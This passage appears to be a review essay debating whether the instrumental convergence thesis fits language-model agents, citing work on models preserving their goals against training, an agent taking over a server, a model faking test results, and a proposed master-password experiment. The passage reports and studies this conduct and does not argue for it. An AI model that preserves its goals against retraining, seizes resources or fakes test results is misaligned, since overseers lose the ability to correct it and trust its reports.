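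The finding does not show that the model derived goal preservation from its other goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to reason at length about how its work would be scored. If so, the habit is partly a by-product of pursuing reward. The model may also have picked up the idea from its training data, since AI researchers have published arguments about it for years. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behaviour. As a safety measure, Cam proposes removing such information from training data. This would also serve as an experiment, because if a model trained on the filtered data still worked out that it should protect its goals, imitation would be a much less likely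 explanation.

### Do models pursue one narrow goal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues only one coherent, narrow goal and chooses everything by its consequences. Amodei says Anthropic's research shows that models are psychologically much more complicated than that, though he thinks training could still produce power-seeking in messier ways. His objection partly resembles Thorstad's point that an agent with several goals may decline a means that would serve one of them.

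In an online discussion of the essay, one critic replied that convergence is a fact about what works, and that it helps to explain markets, biology and computer security. The critic concluded that its absence from present models shows only that they aren't very powerful yet, and argued that a system that never sought power would either be too weak for the most ambitious jobs or lose out to a rival that did.

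Another participant answered with the example of a programming agent. Such an agent might understand that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing the software, and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code exists. People have to work backwards from the goal to do something like reach the Moon, but experts in an established field mostly recognise what to do and do it. On this view, whether the thesis applies to language models depends on how much of their behaviour comes from reasoning backwards from goals and how much from trained responses, and nobody has a good measurement of that.

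The programming example seems to be a counterexample to the claim that competence always brings convergence. The claim about rivals is harder to dismiss, but it relies on selection. If power-seeking systems spread because they beat the others, they would spread whether or not any of them had worked out from its goals that it needed power.

### Has the thesis predicted well?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises the thesis more broadly, grouping it with other sweeping predictions that people made before there was evidence and arguing that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo finds the usual definitions so unclear that the thesis may never have predicted anything specific. In Arepo's view, even the best interpretation Arepo could find has done much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Arepo also criticises how people have applied the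 idea to the Hugging Face attack.

The charges of vagueness and failure are hard to reconcile, because a thesis that predicts nothing can't have a bad record. Arepo picks one interpretation and scores that, which leaves defenders free to say that they meant something else. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that the case for AI catastrophe has no standard version to respond to. One reader objected that they insist on empirical evidence as if no other sort of argument counted. That objection is a fair defence of the theorems about instrumental convergence, but it works poorly for a forecast about what AI companies' products will do.

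Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, rates the record much more highly and says that some forecasters predicted misalignment well by conceptual reasoning. The successes Nardo lists include the rise of chatbots and agents and the size of training runs, which concern what AI can do more than what it will pursue. Misalignment is also a wider category than instrumental convergence, since a model that fakes a test result is misaligned even if it does not pursue power or its own continued operation.

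The thesis is hard to judge against evidence partly because Omohundro applied it to "sufficiently advanced" systems. A chatbot that lets its user close the window therefore doesn't count against it, while an agent that takes over a server seems to count in its favour. The features that the informal argument requires give a somewhat fairer test, because they also imply where convergence should be absent, as it is in chess engines. For language-model agents, the most informative cases would be ones where the explanations predict different behaviour. Researchers could offer an agent a mundane resource that helps with its task but plays no part in stories about power, alongside something like a master password that is useless for the task. An agent that was imitating fiction, or had learned to favour power in training, should be drawn to the password, while one that was reasoning from its goal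 should ignore it and take the mundane resource.
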